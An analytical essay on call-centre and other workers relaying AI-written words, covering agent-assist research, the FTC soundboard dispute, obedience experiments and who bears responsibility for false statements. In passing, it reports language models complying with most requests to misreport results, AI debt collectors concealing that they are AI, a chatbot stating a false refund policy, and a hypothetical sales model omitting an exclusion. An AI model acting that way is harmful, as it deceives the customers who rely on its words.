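An employer that bans live AI help in job interviews may require it at work. In many call centres, the company chooses the model, pays for it and wants workers to use the model's words, so relaying is part of the job. Customers mind this less than an examiner would. Someone who calls about home insurance wants to know what the policy covers, and seldom cares whether the worker could have answered from memory. Most callers also see the company, not the worker, as the principal.

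A wrong or incomplete answer can harm customers. Suppose a customer asks whether a policy covers burst pipes, and the screen shows "Yes, up to $50,000." That is true, but the policy excludes homes that have stood empty for more than 30 days, and the customer has just mentioned spending every winter in Spain. A worker who is busy reading might miss the connection that someone who knows the policy would make.

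### What appears on the worker's screen

Agent-assist software listens to a call and shows the worker what to say next. *Enterprise Sales Copilot* (2026) describes a version that the software company Salesforce demonstrated on insurance sales. A language model picks out the customer's questions from a running transcript, and the program retrieves matching entries from a product database. The model then writes a short answer from those entries, which appears on the worker's screen after an average of 2.8 seconds. Searching company records by hand typically takes 25 to 65 seconds.

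The answer comes from the company's own records, so it is less likely to contain an invented price than one from a general chatbot. But the worker can't check it before speaking without bringing back the long pause. The program may also retrieve the limit for burst pipes but miss the exclusion for empty homes, because the customer didn't ask about it.

Other products supply persuasion as well as facts. Balto's *Best AI Tools for Real-Time Agent Assist on Sales Calls in 2026*, a vendor's marketing page, advertises software that shows the worker a sales pitch, a reply to an objection and a closing sequence when each is needed. Software can also direct what the worker does. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) describes a model that uses the transcript of a sales call, as it grows, to determine when the salesperson should give up. If the salesperson hangs up whenever the model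 advises it, they are relaying a decision rather than words. On real sales conversations, the model would have cut the time spent on failed calls by 54 per cent, and using that time for new calls would raise expected sales by up to 37 per cent.

Employers differ in how far they let workers depart from the on-screen suggestions, and some let workers ignore any of them. But Balto also advertises automated quality checks based on the same standards as its live prompts. If workers lose points in those checks for leaving the script, a worker who stops to ask about the house in Spain may be marked down.

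### Support workers with suggested replies

The best-known evidence on such software comes from written chats, which give workers more time to think than phone calls do. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses with their software. From late 2020, the employer gradually gave 1,636 of them a tool that suggested replies. An AI company had trained the tool on past chats, marking those from top performers. Workers could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

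Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more an hour than before. The most skilled workers also solved a slightly smaller share of their problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New workers gained the most, and after two months with the tool they did as well as workers who had spent more than six months in the job without it.

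Workers followed 38 per cent of the suggestions on average, counting those they copied and those they typed out in very similar words. This figure is weak evidence of independent judgement, because it doesn't show whether the suggestions they rejected were the bad ones. Software outages provide better evidence. When the suggestions disappeared, workers who had used them still did better than before they had the tool, especially if they had followed it closely. They must have learned something from the lines they had been sending, because someone who only copied would have fallen back to their old level.

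The results were less encouraging for the top workers, who followed more suggestions over time even though the suggestions made their chats slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool may have distracted them, or tempted them to accept a ready-made reply instead of thinking of a better one.

A larger experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba had similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 workers with less than a year's experience, who handled order complaints by text chat. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had a tool that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. They could send a suggestion with one click, or copy it into the chat box and edit it before sending.

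Workers used the tool in about 22 per cent of their chats, and they sent its words unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. Access to the tool raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but customers came back with the same problem within three days as often as before. The tool made the service slightly more pleasant without solving more problems, which shows a weakness in using customer satisfaction to judge relayed answers. A customer who gets a quick, friendly reply about burst pipes may rate it highly before finding out that it was incomplete.

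The best workers at Alibaba saw their ratings fall with the tool, and more of their customers had to come back. Ni and colleagues suspect interruption was the cause, because workers handled between two and three chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each customer when they used the tool. They doubt that it was blind copying, because the best workers used the suggestions less than the others did.

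### Live prompts in sales

Evidence on sales is thinner, and some of it comes from people with a product to promote. The developer of SalesRLAgent tested it on 217 sales representatives over 90 days, giving a random group live guidance during their conversations. *SalesRLAgent* (2025) reports that this group turned 43.2 per cent more of its conversations into sales. The system also showed representatives early on which customers were likely to buy, so part of the gain may have come from choosing those customers rather than from speaking more persuasively.

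In an earlier telemarketing experiment with 40 human sales agents and 3,144 customers, a chatbot's help mostly benefited the skilled agents, the opposite of the pattern in customer support. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests this is because the telemarketing chatbot did one stage of the work and left the next, harder stage to the human, while in customer support the model helped during the conversation itself, when novices most needed it. This is plausible, but the two settings differ in the job as well as in the kind of help.

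Even if models can sell, a company might pay people to read out the models' lines because customers treat people differently. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, compared AI and human callers who asked borrowers to make overdue payments. The AI callers were much less effective. Humans later took over the AI's calls, but after a year, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1 per cent less of the original overdue payment than borrowers who had dealt only with humans.

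Other experiments have had different results. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports that when AI debt collectors did not disclose that they were AI and displayed an emotion that suited the situation, they collected 49 to 94 per cent more than humans. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment on loan renewals in which chatbots sold as well as proficient workers if customers did not know they were dealing with a chatbot. Telling customers at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent.

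Together, these experiments give companies a commercial reason to have a person speak the model's words. The customer hears the model's pitch in a human voice and believes they are dealing with a human. None of the experiments tested this combination, so nobody knows whether it would sell better than a good salesperson working alone.

### A persuasive model and a human voice

The strongest evidence that models can out-argue people also comes from text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with either a human or an AI model without being told which. In the first three, the persuader tried to change the other person's opinion on a policy. On a 100-point scale, the models moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers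 did.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

The models' advantage came largely from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to type 54 words. When limited to short replies at a human pace, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

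A worker on the phone can't deliver 294 words in a second either. Reading that reply aloud at an average speed would take just over a minute and a half, and few customers would listen to all of it. A salesperson without a model can also talk much faster than the debaters could type. Much of the models' advantage in text would therefore probably disappear on a call. A model could still help a novice who would otherwise have nothing to say.

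Hackenburg and colleagues did not test relaying, and they turned off copying and pasting so that no human could send a model's words. Their coaching came closest, letting 43 debaters look back at their old conversations and see what the AI would have said at any point. The debaters' persuasiveness rose by one point, which could have been chance. But they had to remember the lesson and write their own replies, whereas a relayer has the next line on the screen.

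The experiments also did not include experienced salespeople. *Selling in the Wild* describes SalesLLM, a set of simulated sales conversations. In Chinese, the best of 15 models matched junior to intermediate human salespeople, but not experts.

One finding was that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and that people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. If customers on sales calls respond the same way, they will not catch a model's mistakes, whether a person or the model is speaking, so someone at the company has to catch them.

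Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. This limits what a single political conversation can achieve, but a salesperson only needs the customer to stay persuaded until they pay.

### The soundboard calls

Years before language models, American telemarketers used "soundboard" software to test how little a person could do on a call and still count as a live caller. The worker listened to the customer and pressed keys to play recorded clips, such as a pitch, an answer or a filler like "I understand", but could also break in and speak. One available clip assured customers that a real person was using recordings to talk to them.

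In 2008 the FTC banned telemarketing calls that deliver a recorded message unless the person has agreed to them in writing. The telemarketing company Call Assistant asked FTC staff whether the ban covered soundboard. *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit appeals court, quotes the company's assurances that its agents heard every word the customer said, decided on the response and could interrupt a recording at any time. In September 2009 Lois Greisman, a senior FTC official, replied that the ban did not apply, explaining that ordinary robocalls lacked a live agent who "controls the content and continuity of what is said".

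Customers then complained that the recordings did not answer their questions, that nobody came on the line when they asked for a person, and that some calls ended when they asked a question. FTC staff also found that companies had one worker hold several conversations at once and used Greisman's letter to defend themselves when customers sued.

Call centres used soundboard because recordings deliver information and disclaimers accurately and cut costs. Recordings also let them employ people whose accent or disability would make them hard for customers to understand on the phone. The trade group argued that the FTC should punish companies that misused the software and leave the others alone. But in early 2016 an industry representative told FTC staff that no call centre would use soundboard if each worker could handle only one call at a time, because it would not be worth the cost.

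In November 2016, Greisman withdrew the 2009 letter and gave companies six months to comply with the ban. She gave two main reasons. First, the ban covers any telemarketing call that delivers a recorded message, including soundboard calls. Second, the 2009 letter had treated the recordings as a substitute for the worker's own voice, but nobody can use their own voice to hold separate conversations with several people at once.

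The Soundboard Association sued, and in *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the staff could reinterpret the rule without a public consultation. He also rejected a free-speech argument based on an exception that lets charities send recorded messages to past donors. A divided D.C. Circuit threw out that judgment a year later because the staff letter was not a final agency decision, so the association could not challenge it in court. Mauro and Coyle (2019) report in *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'* that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The letter therefore stood, but no higher court decided whether Greisman had read the rule correctly.

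### Judging whether the human's part is real

In 2009 the FTC's staff relied on what a soundboard worker was able to do, such as interrupting a recording. By 2016 they were looking at how workers actually handled calls: whether the answers fitted the questions, whether a person stepped in when a customer asked for one, and how many customers each worker had at once. The number of customers was especially revealing, because a worker with four callers can't give any of them full attention, even if the software lets the worker interrupt a recording.

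Greisman's first reason is harsher because it applies however the worker behaves. It covers even a worker with a speech impairment who handles one caller at a time and chooses every clip with care. That worker is exercising independent judgement, much like a job candidate who answers through a synthetic voice.

With agent-assist software, a model chooses the answer and a worker reads it aloud, whereas soundboard workers chose which recorded answer to play. Rules about recordings therefore do not cover agent-assist workers. A 2024 decision by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, does not cover them either, because it applies to AI-generated voices, which it counts as artificial under a separate law on automated calls. A company can comply with both by having a person read from the screen, even if that person decides less than a soundboard worker did.

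An inspector could still ask the staff's factual questions about how many customers each worker serves at once, how many seconds pass between a suggestion and the worker's first word, and how often workers say a planted mistake aloud. The last question would be hard for a company that bought the software so it could hire people who know nothing about insurance, because those workers would have trouble spotting the mistakes.

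### Regulated calls

Rules about what sellers tell customers apply regardless of who or what wrote the words. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids sellers from misrepresenting the cost or main features of what they are selling. It also requires them to disclose the total cost and any important restrictions before the customer agrees to pay. If a worker reads out a wrong price supplied by an AI, the customer has still been misinformed, and it remains to be decided how the worker, the employer and the AI vendor should share the blame.

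An omitted warning is harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Regulators sometimes deal with this by prescribing the exact wording. For 2023, the US government required many brokers selling private Medicare plans (health insurance mainly for older people) to read out a set disclaimer within the first minute of a sales call, telling customers that the broker did not offer every plan in their area. Reading such a warning word for word is better than rephrasing it, and the soundboard companies were right that a recording never leaves out a line. But people wrote and checked that disclaimer beforehand, whereas a model's answer about burst pipes is new, and no fixed disclaimer can cover every customer's circumstances, such as spending the winter in Spain.

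Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, told them in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. In its oversight report for 2026, it suggested that firms monitor and log what goes into a model and what comes out, and track which version they use. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. Its existing rules require firms' communications with customers to be fair, clear and not misleading. This guidance does not specify how much time a worker should have to check a suggested line.

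Record-keeping rules fit live prompts less well. The FTC requires telemarketers to keep a copy of every substantially different script for five years, which is simple for a company with six scripts but harder when a model may write a new line for every caller. Many British investment firms have to record calls about customers' orders, but a recording captures only what people said. A recording of the burst-pipe call would show that the customer mentioned Spain and that the worker never mentioned empty homes. Only a log of the screen would show whether the model had left out the exclusion or the worker had skipped it.

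## Who should answer for relayed words

Even a full log of a sales call isn't enough to determine who should answer for a false statement, partly because answering for it can mean explaining it, taking the blame, paying for the damage or correcting the mistake, and different people may be responsible for each. For example, an insurer may have to pay a customer whom one of its workers misled, even if nobody at head office lied.

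### "You said it, so you answer for it"

The simplest rule gives all these duties to the relayer. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. The relayer chose to say the words.
2. The relayer could have checked them first.
3. The relayer presented the words as their own.
4. Anyone who does this is as answerable for the words as if they had composed them.
5. So the relayer is answerable for relayed words.

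Under this rule, the listener always knows whom to turn to, and relayers who expect to take the blame have a reason to be careful. Aviation has a similar rule. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites a decades-old US regulation that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles.

The argument works well against a volunteer, such as a lawyer who brings a chatbot to a hearing or a candidate who hides one in an interview. Nobody made them use it, and the candidate certainly presents the answers as their own. The second premise seems to hold even though a relayer has no time to check an answer while the listener is waiting, because the volunteer chose to be in that position. Similarly, we blame a driver who falls asleep for setting out tired, even though a sleeping driver can't steer.

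Even for volunteers, the fourth premise goes slightly too far. Someone who makes up a crane's lifting capacity is lying, but an engineer who reads one off a screen may believe it, and is then only reckless. The client's loss is the same in both cases, so the engineer should compensate the client, but does not deserve to be called a liar.

The argument is much weaker against a call-centre worker whose employer insists on the prompts. The worker can refuse to read a line, but risks a bad quality score or the job by doing so. That is still a choice, and anyone should refuse to tell a customer that a dangerous heater is safe. But the manager chose the tool and the pace of the calls, so the comparison with the tired driver applies to the manager rather than the worker. The customer also understands "we cover that" as a promise from the company.

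Junior professionals are closer to the volunteer than to the call-centre worker. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer must follow the rules of conduct even when a senior lawyer orders otherwise. The junior lawyer is excused only if the senior lawyer had reasonably resolved a question on which lawyers could disagree. A trainee whose firm tells her to read a chatbot's unchecked answers to a judge would struggle to use that excuse. This is fair because she is trained to see the problem, and the court relies on that training.

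A worker who was blameless on the call can still have a duty to the customer afterwards. If the worker learns the next day that the answer was wrong, they should tell a supervisor, who should have somebody call the customer back.

### What passing on orders does to people

Some of the evidence on how people behave as intermediaries comes from variations on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram told participants to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard versions with men and with women, 65 per cent of participants continued to 450 volts.

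In 1974, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann ran a version of Milgram's obedience experiment in Australia that split the teacher's role in two. A transmitter passed on the experimenter's orders and an executant gave the shocks. Each real participant played one role, while an actor played the other. More transmitters (54 per cent) than executants (28 per cent) continued to the end. Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, notes that the executants' rate is the lowest on record for a standard version of the experiment. Kilham and Mann's participants may therefore have been unusually defiant in general, so the difference between the two roles is more informative than either figure.

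Other results are consistent with this. *Only giving orders?* cites one of Milgram's variations, in which obedience rose from 65 to 92.5 per cent when another person gave the shocks while the participant looked on. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled data from 740 people in 21 of Milgram's conditions and found eight factors that influenced who went to 450 volts, including how indirect the relation between participant and learner was.

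Blass also describes an unpublished 1982 experiment in which Shelton had participants read a detailed summary of Milgram's work and answer questions about it. They then supervised an actor who was giving the shocks. The actor grew anxious and angry and pleaded to stop, yet 22 of the 24 participants ordered the shocks to continue up to the maximum. They apparently did not connect what they had just read about obedience with what they were doing. A training course that warns relayers about trusting a model may have as little effect.

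*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) scanned participants' brains while a victim received real but mild shocks. Participants sometimes decided whether to order a shock and sometimes passed on the experimenter's order, and another person or a robot pressed the button. In the 23 people with usable scans, brain regions associated with empathy were about equally active in both roles when the victim was shocked, and less active than in people from an earlier study who had pressed the button themselves. So the drop in empathy seems to come from distance from the act, whoever made the decision.

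A sales worker repeats someone else's words, as a transmitter does, but is closer to the executant's position because the worker speaks directly to the person the words may harm and hears the reply. The transmitter in a call centre is the manager, who passes on the company's sales targets and never speaks to a customer. The experiments therefore give more reason to doubt the manager's restraint than the worker's.

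Obedience studies also help explain why relayers say what appears on the screen. Blass showed students a film of an obedient participant and asked them to rank six explanations for his behaviour. They ranked the experimenter's expertise and his right to give orders highest, almost equally. A model appears to have expertise but has no right to give orders. An employer who requires staff to follow the model supplies that right, so a call-centre worker is under both kinds of pressure, while a volunteer is under only the first.

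People can resist instructions more easily when they know the subject. One of Milgram's participants stopped at 255 volts. When the experimenter urged him to continue, saying the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, he replied that he was an electrical engineer and knew what shocks did to people. Call-centre workers who know little about insurance can rarely object in this way, and will mostly assume that their employer wouldn't show them something false.

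### The moral crumple zone

An alternative to the "you said it" rule is that responsibility should follow control. It doesn't in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

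Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators switched off emergency cooling pumps and made the accident much worse. But they had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, so they judged its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had been causing problems for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it. The newspapers attributed the accident to human error by the operators.

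The other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots held the nose up when they should have lowered it. They had four minutes and twenty seconds to recover. American news coverage focused on their mistakes, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other planes.

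Elish points out that the autopilot had met its certification standard, because it gave the pilots the required time to take over. A company that sells agent-assist software can protect itself similarly by stating in its terms that users must verify every answer. If a worker has only three seconds to verify an answer, the clause shifts the blame without preventing mistakes.

The case for tying responsibility to control is partly about fairness, since nobody should be blamed for what they could not prevent. It is also about protecting later customers, because if a company dismisses the worker who read out a false line but does not fix the software, another worker may read out the same line.

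But people with limited control still have some control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car, a Volvo, killed a woman who was wheeling her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own braking system, which would probably have stopped the car in time, did not work while that software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Her job was to watch the road, so she deserved some of the blame, but it is much harder to justify charging nobody else.

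People do not always blame the nearest human. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A software fault made it display that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. The technicians could not have known, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A sales worker's best protection may therefore be a record of what was on the screen.

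### When people blame the model

Blame can also move from people to machines. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) recruited 113 students and analysed the conversations of 98. Each student messaged a partner by phone and tried to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and, in about half the chats, refused to agree on anything. Half the students used an ordinary messaging app, and the rest used one with AI-written replies that they could send with a tap. Afterwards, all the students divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages.

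After failed chats, students with the ordinary app gave their partner 83.5 per cent of the responsibility on average, while students with the AI app gave theirs 64 per cent. Both groups took about the same share themselves, so most of the difference went to the AI. Yet the partner had sent no AI-written replies. After successful chats, the AI got almost no credit.

The experiment has obvious weaknesses. Each failed-chat group had only 24 students, and a few blamed the AI heavily while many gave it little or no blame. Only students with the AI app had the option of blaming it, and people who see a third box on a form may feel they should put something in it. The students also knew that AI was involved, whereas a covert relayer's customer does not, so the result is most relevant after a relayer has been found out. "The AI told me to say it" may then win some sympathy, whether or not it is a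 good excuse, though blaming ChatGPT did not help the witness in *Oneta*.

Elish would presumably object that a model cannot usefully take blame, since it cannot apologise or pay. Blaming the model protects whoever chose to use it. That protection may be fair for a worker who had no say, but it also benefits someone who volunteered to use the model, or a company that would prefer customers to be angry with "the system".

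### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does because we assume they can predict its behaviour. With machines that learn, they cannot do so even in principle, so holding them responsible would be unjust. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody will answer for some of the harm they cause.

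Live relaying may not avoid the problem, even though a person always says the words, because that person may fail the same conditions. Suppose a worker relays a model's answer to a customer. The company that built the model had years to improve it, but did not know that this customer would ask this question. The worker knew the answer for only a few seconds, so nobody had both the knowledge and the time to stop it.

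The usual reply is that people can be responsible for harm without predicting it in detail. An owner who knows their dog bites can be responsible when it bites a visitor, even without knowing which visitor it would be. Similarly, a software company can ask its model a thousand questions about an insurance policy and find that twenty of the answers are false. It can't predict which later answers will be false, but it can expect about twenty in every thousand. It has to decide whether that error rate is low enough to sell the model, and it can fairly be asked to defend that decision.

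The philosopher Daniel Tigard went further in 2021, arguing that there is no special gap in responsibility because our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) replied to such critics by dividing the problem into four. People may be unable to find anyone who deserves blame, anyone who can explain to those affected what happened, or any official who can explain it to the public. The people who build and use a system may also not see preventing harm as their duty.

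This division is useful for relaying because money can close only part of the gap. An engineer's firm can compensate a client who booked a crane for one night when the job took three. But if the client asks why the engineer thought one night was enough, the engineer may have no answer, having never thought about it. Matthias's argument doesn't convincingly show that nobody should pay, but it does much better at describing what is missing when a relayer tries to explain.

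### The organisation and the toolmaker

Another view is that the organisation should answer for its staff and its tools. It chose the software, decided how long each call should take, trained the worker and kept most of the profit. Unlike the worker, it can also correct the mistake for every later customer.

A Canadian tribunal has held a company responsible for its chatbot's words in a case with no human relayer. Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's policy did not allow this. In February 2024 the British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. If a company must answer for a false statement its chatbot displays, it would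 be odd if the company could avoid responsibility by paying someone to read the statement aloud.

Organisations may also need the pressure. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who could earn more by cheating. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and received one cent for each point they reported, up to six cents a roll. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways:

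| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | about 95% |
| They gave the machine a number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They picked example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same. Cheating was most common when people did not have to ask for it explicitly.

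When another 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Human agents often refused to cheat outright, even though they would have earned more by complying. Three of the four language models complied with 98 per cent of such requests and the fourth with 79 per cent. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

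Although none of these people were relayers, the sales manager is in a similar position to the participants with the dial. A manager who wants a salesperson to hide an exclusion has to say so, and the salesperson may refuse. If the manager instead sets a model to maximise sales, the model may leave out the exclusion without the manager ever mentioning it. A worker who relays the model's words and has never read the policy will not notice the omission, and so will not object to it.

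A toolmaker should also answer for uses and errors it could foresee, especially those it advertised or tested for. If its software tends to miss policy exclusions, it can fix the problem for every insurer at once, while each insurer may see only a few complaints.

Regulators disagree about how far an AI company should answer for what people do with its output. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing service could turn a few words from a user into a customer review with invented details. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the tool also had honest uses and that the agency had not shown the tool had harmed anyone. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr.

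The dissenters had a point about general tools, because a company that makes a language model for millions of purposes can't anticipate every insurance policy. Köbis and colleagues tested several warnings against cheating and found that the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed in the user's instructions. A vague reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. A specific ban has to come from somebody who knows the task. On a sales call, that is the vendor or the insurer, who know what an exclusion is and when customers need to hear about it.

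### What the law says now

English and American law make an employer pay for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. The rule extends to fraud. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), the House of Lords held a firm of solicitors liable when its clerk tricked a widow into signing over her property, although the firm gained nothing from it.

Workers can also be liable for their own wrongs. In 1957 the House of Lords decided that an employer could recover money from a lorry driver, Martin Lister, who had carelessly reversed into his father, a colleague, and injured him. The decision was unpopular, and British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the worker had colluded or acted deliberately. In practice, customers sue the company because it has more money.

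A customer who buys something because of a false statement may have a claim for misrepresentation. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, the business that made the contract must pay damages unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A business that relies on a model would need to show how it tested the model and what it did about earlier errors.

Under *Derry v Peek* (1889), a customer suing the worker for deceit would have to prove that the statement was false and that the worker knew it was untrue, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. A worker who believes what is on the screen has not committed deceit. A volunteer who reads out whatever appears, with no opinion on whether it is true, is at greater risk of liability.

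Professionals owe their clients reasonable skill and care, and a court will compare an engineer's advice with what a competent engineer would have said. The client's claim is the same whether the engineer or a model wrote the advice. Professional regulators can also discipline the individual, which is one reason relaying is riskier for an engineer than for a salesperson.

The toolmaker's liability is changing in Europe. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that anyone was careless. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply only to products that go on the market after that date.

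They will help few victims of relayed falsehoods. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, the usual harm from sales calls. It may also exclude bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a painful skin reaction. The preamble to the new directive also excludes information. Courts will have to decide whether a false sentence from a model is a defect in the software or merely information, like the column. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but abandoned it in 2025.

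### A false answer about burst pipes

Suppose the customer who winters in Spain asks the insurer outright, "Am I covered for burst pipes while I'm away from December to March?" The worker reads out the answer on the screen, "Yes, your home is covered for burst pipes all year round." But the policy has an exclusion for homes left empty for more than 30 days. In February a pipe bursts, and the insurer refuses to pay for $18,000 of repairs.

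The worker has been in the job for three weeks and loses points for leaving the script. Two other customers have already complained to the insurer about the same mistake. The vendor built the software on another company's language model and found in its own tests that the software missed an exclusion in about one answer in fifty.

| | Who knew? | Who could have prevented it? | Who gained? |
|---|---|---|---|
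| Worker | Did not know about the exclusion | Only by searching the policy while the customer waited | $10 in commission |
| Employer | Knew about the two complaints | Could have corrected the software or stopped using it for questions about cover | A $1,400 premium |
| Tool vendor | Knew how often its software missed exclusions | Could have displayed the exclusions next to every answer about cover | A monthly fee for each worker |
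| Model developer | Knew that the model sometimes makes false statements | Only by making the model more accurate in general | A few cents for the call |

Under the "you said it" rule, the worker is responsible, despite having known and gained almost nothing. If responsibility follows control, most of it goes to the employer and a good deal to the vendor. The employer had received two complaints about sentences just like this one, which weakens the argument that there is a responsibility gap because nobody foresaw it. Under the organisational view, the employer answers to the customer and can then recover some of the money from the vendor. Under the toolmaker view, responsibility falls first on the vendor, because the missing exclusions were a known fault with a cheap remedy. The developer bears little responsibility under that view, because it had no reason to know about the 30-day rule.

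The customer's legal claim would probably also be against the employer, and the two complaints would make it hard for the employer to prove it had reasonable grounds to trust the answer. That is also the fairest result. The employer should pay the claim, explain what happened and contact other customers who received the same answer. The vendor should fix the software and share the cost, although software contracts often limit what a vendor has to pay. The worker's only duty should be to report the mistake on learning of it.

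Small changes to the facts would change who is to blame. If a trainer had explained the 30-day rule that morning, the worker should have stopped at the words "all year round" and would deserve part of the blame. If the worker had secretly used a private chatbot against company rules, most of the blame would be the worker's, though the insurer would probably still have to pay because the call was part of the job. If the insurer had heard no complaints and had tested the software carefully, it would deserve little blame but should still pay, because it can spread the cost of rare mistakes over all its customers, while this customer would otherwise have to find $18,000.

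### A candidate who promised to relay

In all these cases, the listener does not know that a model is composing the words. Victor Miller, a library worker in Cheyenne, Wyoming, was open about this when he stood for mayor in 2024. He promised to let VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's tools, make all the decisions. VIC would read the council papers and decide how to vote, and Miller would attend the meetings and sign the documents. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that only a human qualified to vote could hold the office, but Miller was the candidate on the ballot. He lost in the August primary with about 3 per cent of the vote.

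The third premise of the "you said it" rule does not apply to Miller, who never presented VIC's words as his own. But that premise is not essential. Miller would still have had to answer for the decisions he relayed, because a mayor's decisions are acts as well as words, and the city has to carry them out whoever wrote them. His openness would have protected him only from the charge of deceiving voters.

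His supporters could reply that voters would have agreed to the arrangement. That is true of those who voted for him, and they could hardly complain later that he kept his promise. But a mayor also governs people who voted for someone else, and even his supporters could not have known in advance what VIC would decide about a particular road or fire station.

Miller would also have had far more control than the worker on the insurance call. He could have read each decision days before a vote, asked the city's lawyers about it and rejected it. He promised not to use that power, but he would still have had it. He also designed the arrangement and volunteered for the blame, so "moral crumple zone" describes his position poorly.

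OpenAI had some control too. During the campaign it shut down the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, and Miller had to set up another version. If he had won, OpenAI, a California company, could have switched off or altered the adviser that made Cheyenne's decisions without a vote by anyone in Wyoming. OpenAI would then have been accountable for careless changes to the model, but Miller, as mayor, would still have been accountable for the city's decisions. If VIC had closed a fire station and a house nearby had burned down, the owner would have been right to go to Miller, who would have signed the order but might not have been able to explain it.

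## What should be disclosed, by whom and to whom

Victor Miller told the voters of Cheyenne that a chatbot would make his decisions. He could have truthfully said only that he used AI, but voters might then have thought he used it just for minor tasks such as checking spelling. A relayer who wants to be open has to choose which facts to disclose, and different facts matter to different people.

### Four separate disclosures

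The engineer on the footbridge call could tell the client any of four things.

| What the engineer discloses | What the client can do about it | Whose interest it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses AI | Very little | The firm's, because it can later say that it told everyone |
| A model is writing the answers | Discount them, or ask what the engineer thinks | The client's, and that of anyone else who relies on the answers |
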